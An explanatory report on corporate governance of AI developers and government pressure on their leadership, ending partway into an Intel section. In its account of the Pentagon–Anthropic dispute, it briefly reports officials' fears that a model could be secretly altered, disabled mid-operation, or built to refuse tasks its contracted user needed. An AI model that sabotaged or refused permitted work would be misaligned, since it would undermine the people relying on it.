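# Should governments direct or influence the leadership of private AI developers?

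## Who chooses an AI developer's leaders, and how a state can intervene

A handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. "Private" here means not owned by a state, so the term includes companies that sell shares on a stock exchange, as Anthropic has done since 19 November 2026. The owners of a private company usually choose its leaders through a board of directors. Governments can still influence that choice, and what the leaders then do, by criticising a chief executive in public, threatening to cancel contracts, setting legal standards for senior posts, refusing to approve a deal, or buying shares. For example, the US president played a part in the reinstatement of Jensen Huang as chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia in November 2026.

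An AI developer is a company that trains advanced AI models, which excludes chip makers such as Nvidia and Intel. Its leadership consists of the chief executive, the other senior executives and the board. A state can have influence over selection, which means affecting who leads the company, or influence over decisions, which means affecting what the leaders decide while leaving them in post. Where a state can exert either kind of influence depends on who holds power inside the company.

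### How a company appoints and removes its chief executive

The board hires the chief executive, supervises their work and can dismiss them. Anthropic's 2023 explanation of its governance, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes the default in American corporate law, under which shareholders elect the directors, can remove them, and can sue them for failing in their legal duties. Shareholders do not normally vote on the chief executive, so to get a new one they have to persuade the directors or replace them.

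Shareholders can enforce directors' fiduciary duty, which is the legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the company and its shareholders. Care means informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty means not putting their own interests first. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes a norm in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, that financial returns to shareholders should come first when profit and safety conflict. The paper adds that safety-minded managers still have considerable discretion under the business judgment rule, because courts seldom second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and with proper information.

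Fiduciary duty, which obliges directors to serve only the company, can make a board more likely to yield to political pressure. Suppose an official tells a board that a large contract depends on replacing the chief executive. Directors who keep a capable chief executive and lose the contract may have to justify the loss to shareholders, while directors who give in can plausibly claim to have protected the company.

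Some developers have become public benefit corporations, a Delaware form whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Directors may therefore give up profit for safety, but the public gets no vote and no right to sue, as Anthropic concedes in its 2023 explanation. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the form alone does little to stop a company from treating its public purpose as a pretext.

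Founders often keep control more simply, through shares with extra votes. If a founder owns ten of a company's 100 shares, and each of those ten carries ten votes while every other share carries one, the founder casts 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%. The founder can then choose the directors, who choose the chief executive. If the founder is also the chief executive, the board still has the formal power to dismiss them, but any directors who used it could expect to lose their seats.

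### Who can remove the chief executive at five developers

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has final authority over OpenAI. The Foundation appoints every director of the company, according to Fortune (2026), and its safety committee has a veto. Under the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, the Foundation can also replace those directors at any time. It cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it can appoint a board that will. How effective a check this is depends on who sits on the Foundation's own board. McDonnell and Rozenshtein, writing about OpenAI's earlier structure, pointed out that the nonprofit's directors choose their successors and answer to no shareholders. That board fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within a week. When the new structure took effect, most of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's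 board.

Meta is the clearest example of founder control. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and holds super-voting shares. This arrangement is common among technology companies and protects founders from shareholder pressure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Google belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half of the votes through shares with ten votes each. Since they gave up the chief executive's post in 2019, the company has been run by someone who does not control the vote and who, unlike Zuckerberg, could realistically be dismissed. xAI has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, and its stock-market listing concentrated power with him, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab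 via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Anthropic divides the power to choose its directors between two bodies. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, an independent trust has the right to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on the remaining directors and on most other matters. The trust's majority is four of the seven seats, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

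| Developer | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can replace those directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | The OpenAI Foundation, for every seat |
| Anthropic | The company's board of seven | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four seats; the co-founders, with 50.1% of the vote, for the other three |
| Google | The board of its parent, Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom Page and Brin have long held a majority of votes |
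| Meta | The company's board | Shareholders, among whom Zuckerberg, the chief executive, has long held a majority of votes |
| xAI | The board of its parent, SpaceX, which Musk runs | SpaceX's shareholders, among whom Musk is dominant |

Whom a government would have to pressure to replace a chief executive therefore depends on the company. At OpenAI, it would have to pressure the Foundation's directors, and at Meta, only Zuckerberg himself. Founder control makes a leader as hard for governments to remove as for investors, but it also means that an official who can intimidate the founder can influence the whole company.

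### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most elaborate attempt by any of the five to keep both executives and investors from controlling the choice of leaders. In 2023 Anthropic described the Trust as having five trustees with no financial stake in the company and with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's board picked the first five, and trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic said it chose this design because AI may do great harm to people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain with it, while ordinary corporate law makes directors answer only to shareholders. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) had served as Anthropic's outside counsel, so their *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* is an insider's account.

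The Trust's power comes from a special class of share, Class T, which has no claim on profits and generally carries no vote except on the directors the Trust elects. Anthropic phased in this power, and Trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board only when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the matter on an online forum, dates Anthropic's announcement of the majority to 14 April 2026, but answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust now really elects a majority.

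Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the Trust can remove him through its power to appoint and remove a majority of the board. He said this in an interview with Bloomberg Originals, which TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO* summarises. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no direct power of dismissal in the prospectus. The trustees would have to replace any of their four directors who wanted to keep Amodei, then rely on the four to outvote the other three. They could strongly expect the four to do so but could not instruct them, because directors owe their duties to the company and not to the trustees.

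The co-founders also hold power through Anthropic's share structure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale. The co-founders hold a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, and that share always casts 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Their combined stake is only about 10%, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the share. Any four of the seven can therefore decide, which Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* presents as somewhat alarming. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair, each have one of the seven votes.

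Critics have long doubted that the Trust could do anything that powerful shareholders opposed. The 2023 explanation mentioned "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Before the prospectus appeared, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the Trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. The prospectus addresses the secrecy more fully than the doubts about the Trust's power. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if they act together with the employees, whose class of shares carries votes on certain special matters. On his reading, the founders will largely run the company while enough of them stay, and the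 Trust will run it afterwards.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, under the filing the board will split into three groups of directors with three-year terms once most of the founders have gone and the Class F share has lapsed, so that no single election can replace all of them. For now, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so its nominating committee need not be independent, and it has put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

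A case from outside the AI industry suggests that formal rights like these can fail under pressure. Fried and Reiter, in an argument recounted by Fortune, cite Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried to stop sales in territory under Israeli control. Its parent company, Unilever, overrode them in 2022 and later spun off its own ice cream business. Anthropic's trustees have a stronger position than those directors did, because they elect most of the company's board and Anthropic has no parent company. But Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding in 2021, and the trustees have never had to show that they could remove a chief executive who refused to leave and had his co-founders' support.

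The Trust also addresses only the worry about financial motives. A trustee who owns no shares has no reason to want a higher share price, but may still care a great deal about whether the company survives. An official who can endanger the company could therefore use that threat to bargain with the trustee.

### The means open to a state

A state can intervene in ways that range from a remark by a minister to outright ownership. The table below lists them roughly in order, from those that leave the company the most choice to those that leave it the least. It also shows what legal basis the state needs, whether the measure applies to everyone in the same position or to one company, and whether a court can review it. The entries describe what is usual in the United States and similar legal systems, though individual statutes differ.

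| Means | What the state does | Legal basis | Generality | Review by a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment | An official praises or criticises a leader | None needed | One person or company | Very rare |
| Private request | An official asks a board or a leader for something | None needed | One company | Very rare; often there is no record |
| Conditional benefit | The state offers contracts, money or lighter rules on terms | Procurement, subsidy or regulatory law | Open to all who qualify, or a single deal | Partial |
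| Threat | An official warns of a loss if the company refuses | None for the threat; perhaps one for the loss | One company | Possible, if the company sues and can prove the threat |
| Fitness test | A regulator bars people who fall short of a legal standard | Statute with criteria | Everyone who seeks the post | Usual, often after a hearing |
| Veto | The state blocks a deal, an appointment or a change of structure | Statute, or special share rights | A type of transaction, case by case | Varies; weak on national security |
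| Appointment or removal | The state names or dismisses a director or executive | Statute, rescue terms or share rights | Usually one company | Depends on the instrument |
| Ownership | The state votes its shares | Purchase, rescue or nationalisation law | One company | Limited, since a shareholder need not give reasons |

Informal pressure, also called jawboning, consists of requests, criticism or threats that officials make, in public or in private, without a formal legal order. It is coercion only when officials try to get someone to act by threatening to leave them worse off than they are entitled to be. A fitness test is a legal standard of honesty, competence or security that a person must meet to hold a senior post. A veto may come from a regulator's power to approve a transaction or from a golden share. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say of the first kind over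 OpenAI's restructuring. A golden share gives its holder, usually a state, special rights such as a veto or a board seat, regardless of the size of the stake.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein offer proposals for AI developers at several of these levels. As conditional benefits, they suggest that companies with stronger internal governance could receive lighter regulation, a preference in government contracts, or access to a shared pool of intellectual property. At the far end, they consider a federal charter that every company would need in order to develop AI. The regulator could impose governance requirements and revoke the charter of a company that behaved unsafely. They also discuss government-appointed directors or board observers. They would limit the state to one or a few seats, enough to gain information and "some voice in decisions" without control, and they liken the idea to a proposal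 that bank regulators hold a golden share in the most important banks. They caution that nobody yet knows whether any of these governance structures restrains risk-taking, so a state that rewards one may supervise less without any gain in safety.

Ownership is the strongest means in the table only if the shares carry control. A government that bought every Class A share in Anthropic, the class on sale to the public, would have at most 49.9% of the general vote and no say in choosing the four directors the Trust elects. A single golden share with the right to approve appointments would give it far more say. The Trust's own shares work on the same principle, since they have no claim on profits but elect most of the board.

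The state's most severe powers are often not the ones the law limits most tightly. A fitness test can end a career, but published criteria, evidence, a hearing and an appeal to a court can all limit the regulator. A threat leaves the company formally free to refuse, but it may rest on discretionary power, which an official can use without published criteria, stated reasons or review. A chief executive who fails a rule-bound fitness test knows why and can contest the finding, while one who leaves after a telephone call to the board's chair may never learn what the caller offered or threatened. An argument against one state measure may therefore not apply to a more severe measure that the law controls better.

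### Selection and decisions

McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe the core of governance as "power over decisions and power over who those decision-makers are." A state can seek either kind of power. In February 2026 the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and in June the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, as Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports. Both measures concerned what Anthropic's leaders decided, and neither was conditional on who those leaders were.

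This suggests classifying state action by its terms. An action influences selection if its terms depend on who holds the post, and influences decisions if they depend on what the holder does. Its consequences cannot separate the two, because almost any state action can eventually lead to a chief executive losing the job, as a tax increase might if it ruined the year's results.

A subpoena to a chief executive is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, which the recipient can ask a court to set aside. Although it is addressed to a person, it counts as an intervention in the company's decisions rather than in the choice of its leaders, because it leaves the chief executive in post. It only narrowly fits that category, since it compels testimony or documents and does not tell the company what to build or sell. Embarrassing testimony may later lead the board to act, but the board then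 makes its own judgement. If an official offers to withdraw the subpoena in return for the chief executive's resignation, however, the state is using it to select the company's leadership.

A rule that requires every large developer to submit to outside audits is a clearer case of influence over decisions, because it applies whoever is in charge. Legislators can still influence who leads by adding fitness tests to such a rule, for instance by requiring a safety officer with certain qualifications or disqualifying executives who lie to the auditors. It is therefore better to classify each clause of a statute separately.

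In April 2026 the Trump administration pushed Collin Burns out as director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's hub for testing advanced AI models, after four days in the job. The reason was his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow. This was plainly a decision about who should lead, but it lies outside the question because the centre belongs to the Commerce Department and the government was choosing its own official. One may think that the administration chose badly or treated Burns unfairly without taking a view on whether it may choose a private company's leaders. If it had instead told Anthropic to part with an executive because of that person's connections, the grounds might have been much the same, but the state would have been influencing a private developer's choice of leaders.

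The removal may still have affected Anthropic. People who hope to serve in government might hesitate to work there, and the company might see the episode as a sign of disfavour. If officials intended that signal, it would count as informal pressure, and it would have to be judged by what they were asking Anthropic's leaders to do. Straight Arrow's account of the dismissal mentions no demand on the company.

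Influence over who leads a developer is also hard to separate from influence over its decisions, because control over the first is often valuable as a way to control the second. A government that fails to change a developer's policy may try to change its chief executive, and a chief executive who knows this may change the policy first. The state would then have influenced a decision by threatening to influence selection, without anyone leaving the company.

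## When government pressure becomes coercion

An official who wants something from a company's leaders can persuade them, bargain with them or coerce them. Persuasion gives the leaders information or reasons without changing their options, as when an official shows a board evidence that its chief executive has hidden a conflict of interest. Bargaining adds an option, because the official offers something the company has no claim to and withholds it if the company declines. Coercion threatens to leave the company worse off than it is entitled to be if it refuses. The same request can be any of these, depending on what the official can take away and whether the company had a right to it.

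### Threats, offers and the baseline

In his essay *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a way to tell threats from offers. His test uses a baseline, which is the normal and expected course of events without the proposal. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves the person worse off than the baseline. It is an offer if refusing leaves them at the baseline and accepting would make them better off.

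The difficulty is that "expected" can mean either likely or morally required. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer when compared with what usually happens, but a threat when compared with how anyone ought to treat another person. Nozick classed it as a threat because the slave would prefer the morally required course. Alan Wertheimer argued in *Coercion* (1987), from a survey of American law, that the baseline is a moral one, set by what the person has a right to. He added that a wrongful proposal coerces only someone who has no reasonable alternative to giving in. A threat to cancel one small order would therefore not coerce a company with thousands of other customers, however improper the threat was.

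People who agree on every fact can disagree about whether an official coerced a company, because they disagree about what the company was entitled to. Some philosophers think a definition of coercion shouldn't depend on such entitlements. G. A. Cohen objected to building rights into the definition of force, since it would then follow that nobody forces a justly convicted prisoner to stay in prison. Similarly, a regulator who threatens a lawful fine for breaking a valid rule does not coerce anyone in the sense used here, even though the regulator intends the fine to hurt. This narrow sense is still the useful one for this subject, because hardly anyone denies that states may enforce valid laws against companies. The disagreement is about pressure that goes further.

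### A chief executive and a contract renewal

Suppose an official at a defence agency calls the chair of an AI developer's board, suggests that the company needs a new chief executive, and mentions that its federal contract is up for renewal. Renewal would bring the company $100 million in profit.

If renewal was due, the call was a threat, however polite the wording. For example, the contract may promise an extension once the company meets certain targets, and the company may have met them. Its baseline is then $100 million, so refusing would mean losing that money.

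Many renewals are discretionary, so the agency may lawfully keep the company or go to a competitor. A company with no right to a contract may still have a right to fair consideration, even if the official might claim to be only withholding a favour. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on a right of this kind in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her main ruling on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. She held that officials could not take away a company's eligibility to compete for federal work, and damage its reputation in the process, without a fair procedure. If the developer in the example had a 60% chance of renewal on its merits, its baseline is an expected $60 million, and an official who threatens to cut that chance to zero is threatening to take away that amount.

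The answer is different if who the chief executive is matters to the work. When a contract requires a security clearance that the chief executive cannot get, an agency that considered the company fairly would still look elsewhere, so an official who explains this is only giving a warning.

Suppose the agency's staff had already found a cheaper supplier, and the company's chance of renewal had fallen to 5%. An official who promises to rescue the contract in return for a new chief executive is making an offer rather than a threat, because a company that refuses still has its 5% chance. The deal would still wrong taxpayers, who would pay more than they needed to, and the cheaper supplier, which would lose a competition it should have won. The official would also be using public money to buy influence over who runs the company. If the official had created the doubts about renewal in order to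 make this offer, the right baseline would be the company's chance before that interference.

A board rarely knows which of these situations it is in, because the agency holds the assessments. An official can exploit this by keeping the link between the contract and the chief executive vague, so that the board fears a threat the official can later deny making. The board also cannot use the government's usual behavior as its baseline, because an administration that regularly punished companies for refusing would lead every company to expect punishment. Its next demand would then look like an offer of leniency.

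### How US courts identify a threat

American law on informal pressure comes mostly from cases about speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. One distributor stopped selling listed books, though no court had found them obscene, and police officers visited him to ask what he had done about the lists. The commission could not punish anyone itself, and the state maintained that it was only giving advice. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers, reasoning that people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" from public officers.

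*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers as head of New York's Department of Financial Services. She was investigating insurance policies that companies sold in partnership with the National Rifle Association (NRA), some of which broke state law. According to the NRA, she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in other infractions if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An official may criticise a group and urge others to avoid it, but may not use regulatory power against its business partners to punish or suppress its speech.

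Lower courts had developed four factors for separating persuasion from coercion, and the justices in *Vullo* treated them as useful guides, none of them decisive:

- the official's wording and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the company
- whether the company perceived a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

In the renewal example, the official has power over the contract and brings up both the contract and the chief executive in the same call. A court could find that this was a threat even though the official never stated one. Even then, the company might not win damages. When *Vullo* went back to the appeals court, the court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

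*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) dealt with who can sue. Two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court overturned their injunction by six votes to three without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. To get an injunction, the users had to show that pressure from a particular official would probably lead a platform to restrict the users' posts in the near future. They could not show this, since the platforms had their own reasons for moderating such posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure.

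### What speech law leaves unprotected

These cases protect a company's choice of leader only when an official objects to something the leader or the company has said. If an official threatened a company's contract because its chief executive had criticised the president, the threat would punish speech, and the company could invoke *Vullo*. If the official objected to the chief executive's foreign investments or poor safety record, or just wanted someone more cooperative, the threat might be equally coercive without punishing speech. The Supreme Court has held that government may not interfere in a church's choice of ministers, but it has recognised no comparable right for ordinary businesses.

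The company would then have to rely on other law. It could argue that officials had denied it the fair procedure that the Fifth Amendment requires, or that an agency had violated the Administrative Procedure Act by exceeding its powers or acting without adequate reasons. These claims usually require an official act to challenge, such as the cancellation of a contract, and there may be none if a telephone call is enough to make the board give in.

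A chief executive who lost their job could easily show injury, but would face the causation problem that defeated the users in *Murthy*. They would have to show that the board acted because of the official, and directors can usually cite disappointing results or a loss of confidence. The company would have better evidence, but a board that gave in to avoid a fight with the government has little reason to start one afterwards, so in practice the law mainly helps companies that refuse.

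### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic refused, and its dispute with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, led to rulings on nearly all of these claims. Most of the history here comes from undisputed facts in Lin's order. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, the terms governing the department's use of Claude ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

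In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on a new departmental platform. The department insisted that Anthropic remove every restriction and let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

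The department's spokesman said in February that it wanted neither use, according to the radio station WFMD, so the practical question was who would decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this clear when he told Amodei at a meeting on 24 February that the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it.

At the end of that meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some of them six months to do so. He threatened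 "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose its systems to sabotage or disruption. The department issued two on the same day under separate statutes, and Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. On 9 March, Anthropic sued in Lin's court in San Francisco over the designation under Section 3252, a military procurement law, and over the announcements by Trump and Hegseth. The same day, it challenged the designation under Section 4713, which applies across federal procurement, directly in the US Court of Appeals for the District of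 Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit).

### The ruling in California

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Government lawyers argued that a contract negotiation involved no speech. Lin disagreed, citing *Vullo* to support the view that an attack on business relationships can be an attempt to suppress speech.

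She relied largely on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. The government's entire analysis was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, who wrote that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have done the same even if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, but Lin found that it had not shown this. The two restrictions had applied for years while the department praised the product, and nobody in government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin also thought it inconsistent for the government to call Anthropic a danger days after threatening to treat it as essential to national security.

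The technical case against Anthropic also weakened. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and government lawyers did not contest this. They argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin answered that the department tests each version before using it.

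She also held that officials had denied Anthropic a fair procedure by publicly barring it from federal work without first giving it a chance to answer. In her view, the designation also exceeded the statute, because Congress had defined the risk under section 3252 as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" and had not authorised the secretary to make contractors drop a supplier altogether. She accepted that the department was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

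Hegseth announced a wider boycott than the government's lawyers would defend in court. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the lawyers said contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm before anyone had established what the law allowed, and the company estimated that full enforcement would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

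### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. It weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. The other two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

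Government lawyers argued that judges should defer most of all to predictions about national security. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had abandoned his original claim of an "operational veto" and was now searching for another justification. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* quotes both briefs. The only outside brief for the government came from the America First Policy Institute, which argued that officials accountable to the public should decide how to conduct a war. It added that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. That risk is a good reason for the department to stop relying on Claude, but it is no reason to stop the federal housing finance agency from using it or a defence contractor from buying it for civilian work.

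On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that section 4713 covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate a technology's operation, so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that Anthropic lost the business because it refused the contract terms, regardless of what it had said in public.

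Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the facts. Katsas said that he had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in California, where the statute required an adversary, and his decision does not bar Anthropic from the whole federal government. But he stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, while Lin found that the two disputed limits in the department's version were purely contractual. The judges also disagreed about why Hegseth acted, though he had signed both designations on the same day over the same dispute. Lin was also judging the president's order and the boycott, and much of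 her evidence came from the language of those announcements. The majority's explanation fits a narrow exclusion better, since a department might reasonably drop a supplier that had the same restrictions but had said nothing publicly. It still has to account for Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's behaviour in the press among the reasons for distrusting the company.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate which threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

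### Bargaining and coercion in the same ultimatum

Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February combined bargaining with coercion. The department had no duty to keep buying Claude, so threatening to stop was hard bargaining. Threatening to make other agencies and private contractors drop Anthropic was coercive, because the company was entitled to compete for other federal work and to trade with willing customers. The section 4713 exclusion, which also covers contractors' work for the department, is disputed. If Katsas was right that Congress had given the department the power to impose it, Anthropic lost nothing to which it had a legal right, but if Henderson was right, the exclusion left the company worse off than it was entitled to be.

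Hegseth attacked Amodei by name, but any chief executive who accepted the new terms would have satisfied him, so the dispute was about the company's decisions rather than who should lead it. David Sacks, who co-chairs a presidential advisory council, went further and called for Amodei to step aside.

Even so, the government's argument came close to being about who should lead the company. Once its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models, Lin wrote, the only factor specific to Anthropic was "trust", and officials had based their distrust partly on Amodei's public statements. A government that distrusts a company because of what its chief executive says has an obvious reason to want a different one. Even if no one asked them to replace him, directors might conclude that doing so was the easiest way to win back the government's business.

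Within a few days, officials had used or threatened a government-wide ban, a boycott by private companies, compelled supply and criminal prosecution. Any board that now receives a mild request about its chief executive knows the government could take such measures, whether the company trains AI models or makes chips, as Intel and Nvidia do. Under *Vullo*, a court would consider that context. But context alone cannot make a request coercive, or officials could never ask a company for anything. The official must also give some sign of connecting the request with a loss to the company.

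Lawsuits gave Anthropic slow and partial protection. It waited four weeks for Lin's injunction and six months for her final ruling, and the D.C. Circuit never suspended the other designation. Yet the company kept its two restrictions. By April the White House was discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. Anthropic had a reasonable alternative to giving in because the government badly wanted its product and it had large private revenues. A smaller supplier that depended on federal contracts might not have one, and the same ultimatum would meet Wertheimer's condition about choice much more clearly.

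### Complaints about executives' public warnings

A borderline case arose in October 2026, when officials complained about AI executives' public statements. The previous month, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that their most advanced models were dangerous and called for regulation and independent testing. Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*. Lawmakers and White House advisers then told Axios that the industry's leaders were becoming a serious political problem and should build their products quietly and safely, as leaders in other industries do. NDTV's *AI कंपनियों से अमेरिका परेशान, व्हाइट हाउस ने भेजा 'साइलेंट मैसेज'*, a Hindi account of the Axios article, adds that Senator Bernie Moreno had written to Anthropic's Dario Amodei complaining about his alarming remarks.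 Kommersant's *Axios*, a Russian summary, says that the officials' main advice was to do and say less, and that the Federal Trade Commission was preparing an investigation of both companies.

Some of the complaints were about conduct. Administration officials accused Anthropic of failing to tell Trump at a September meeting that its models had affected government websites. Anthropic says it informed the authorities once it had finished its internal checks, according to Life.ru's *От процветания до апокалипсиса*. A government has good reason to want such information promptly, and asking for it does not restrict what executives may say about AI in general.

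Moreno's letter was persuasion, because a single senator can embarrass a company but cannot cancel its contracts or open a case against it. The White House advisers are harder to classify because they work for a president who had already used federal power against Anthropic, and because they were objecting to speech, which the First Amendment protects much more directly than a choice of chief executive. The investigation gave the companies a further reason to be careful. But none of the accounts reports that an adviser linked it to the executives' statements or mentioned any other penalty, and they describe remarks to a journalist, not demands to a company. On that evidence, the advisers criticised the executives but did not coerce them. An offer to drop the investigation in return for silence would closely resemble what the NRA accused Vullo of doing.

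Executives may stop giving warnings even without such an offer. The public would then learn less about the risks of the companies' models and could not tell whether officials had persuaded the executives or frightened them.

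## Presidential pressure on boards: Intel in 2025 and Nvidia in 2026

President Trump has twice tried to influence who runs a large American chip maker. In August 2025 he demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, and in November 2026 he pressed Nvidia's board to take back a chief executive who had just left. Neither company is mainly an AI developer, but both cases are close precedents for AI developers. Their directors work under the same corporate law and would deal with the same president.

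### Intel and the demand for Lip-Bu Tan's resignation

Lip-Bu Tan became Intel's chief executive in March 2025. He had previously run Cadence Design Systems, a chip-design software company, and had invested widely in Chinese technology companies. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to selling its products illegally to a Chinese military university while Tan was in charge. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to Intel's chair about both matters. On 7 August Trump posted that Tan was "highly conflicted" and had to resign immediately. Tan told Intel's staff that he had always acted legally and that the board supported him.

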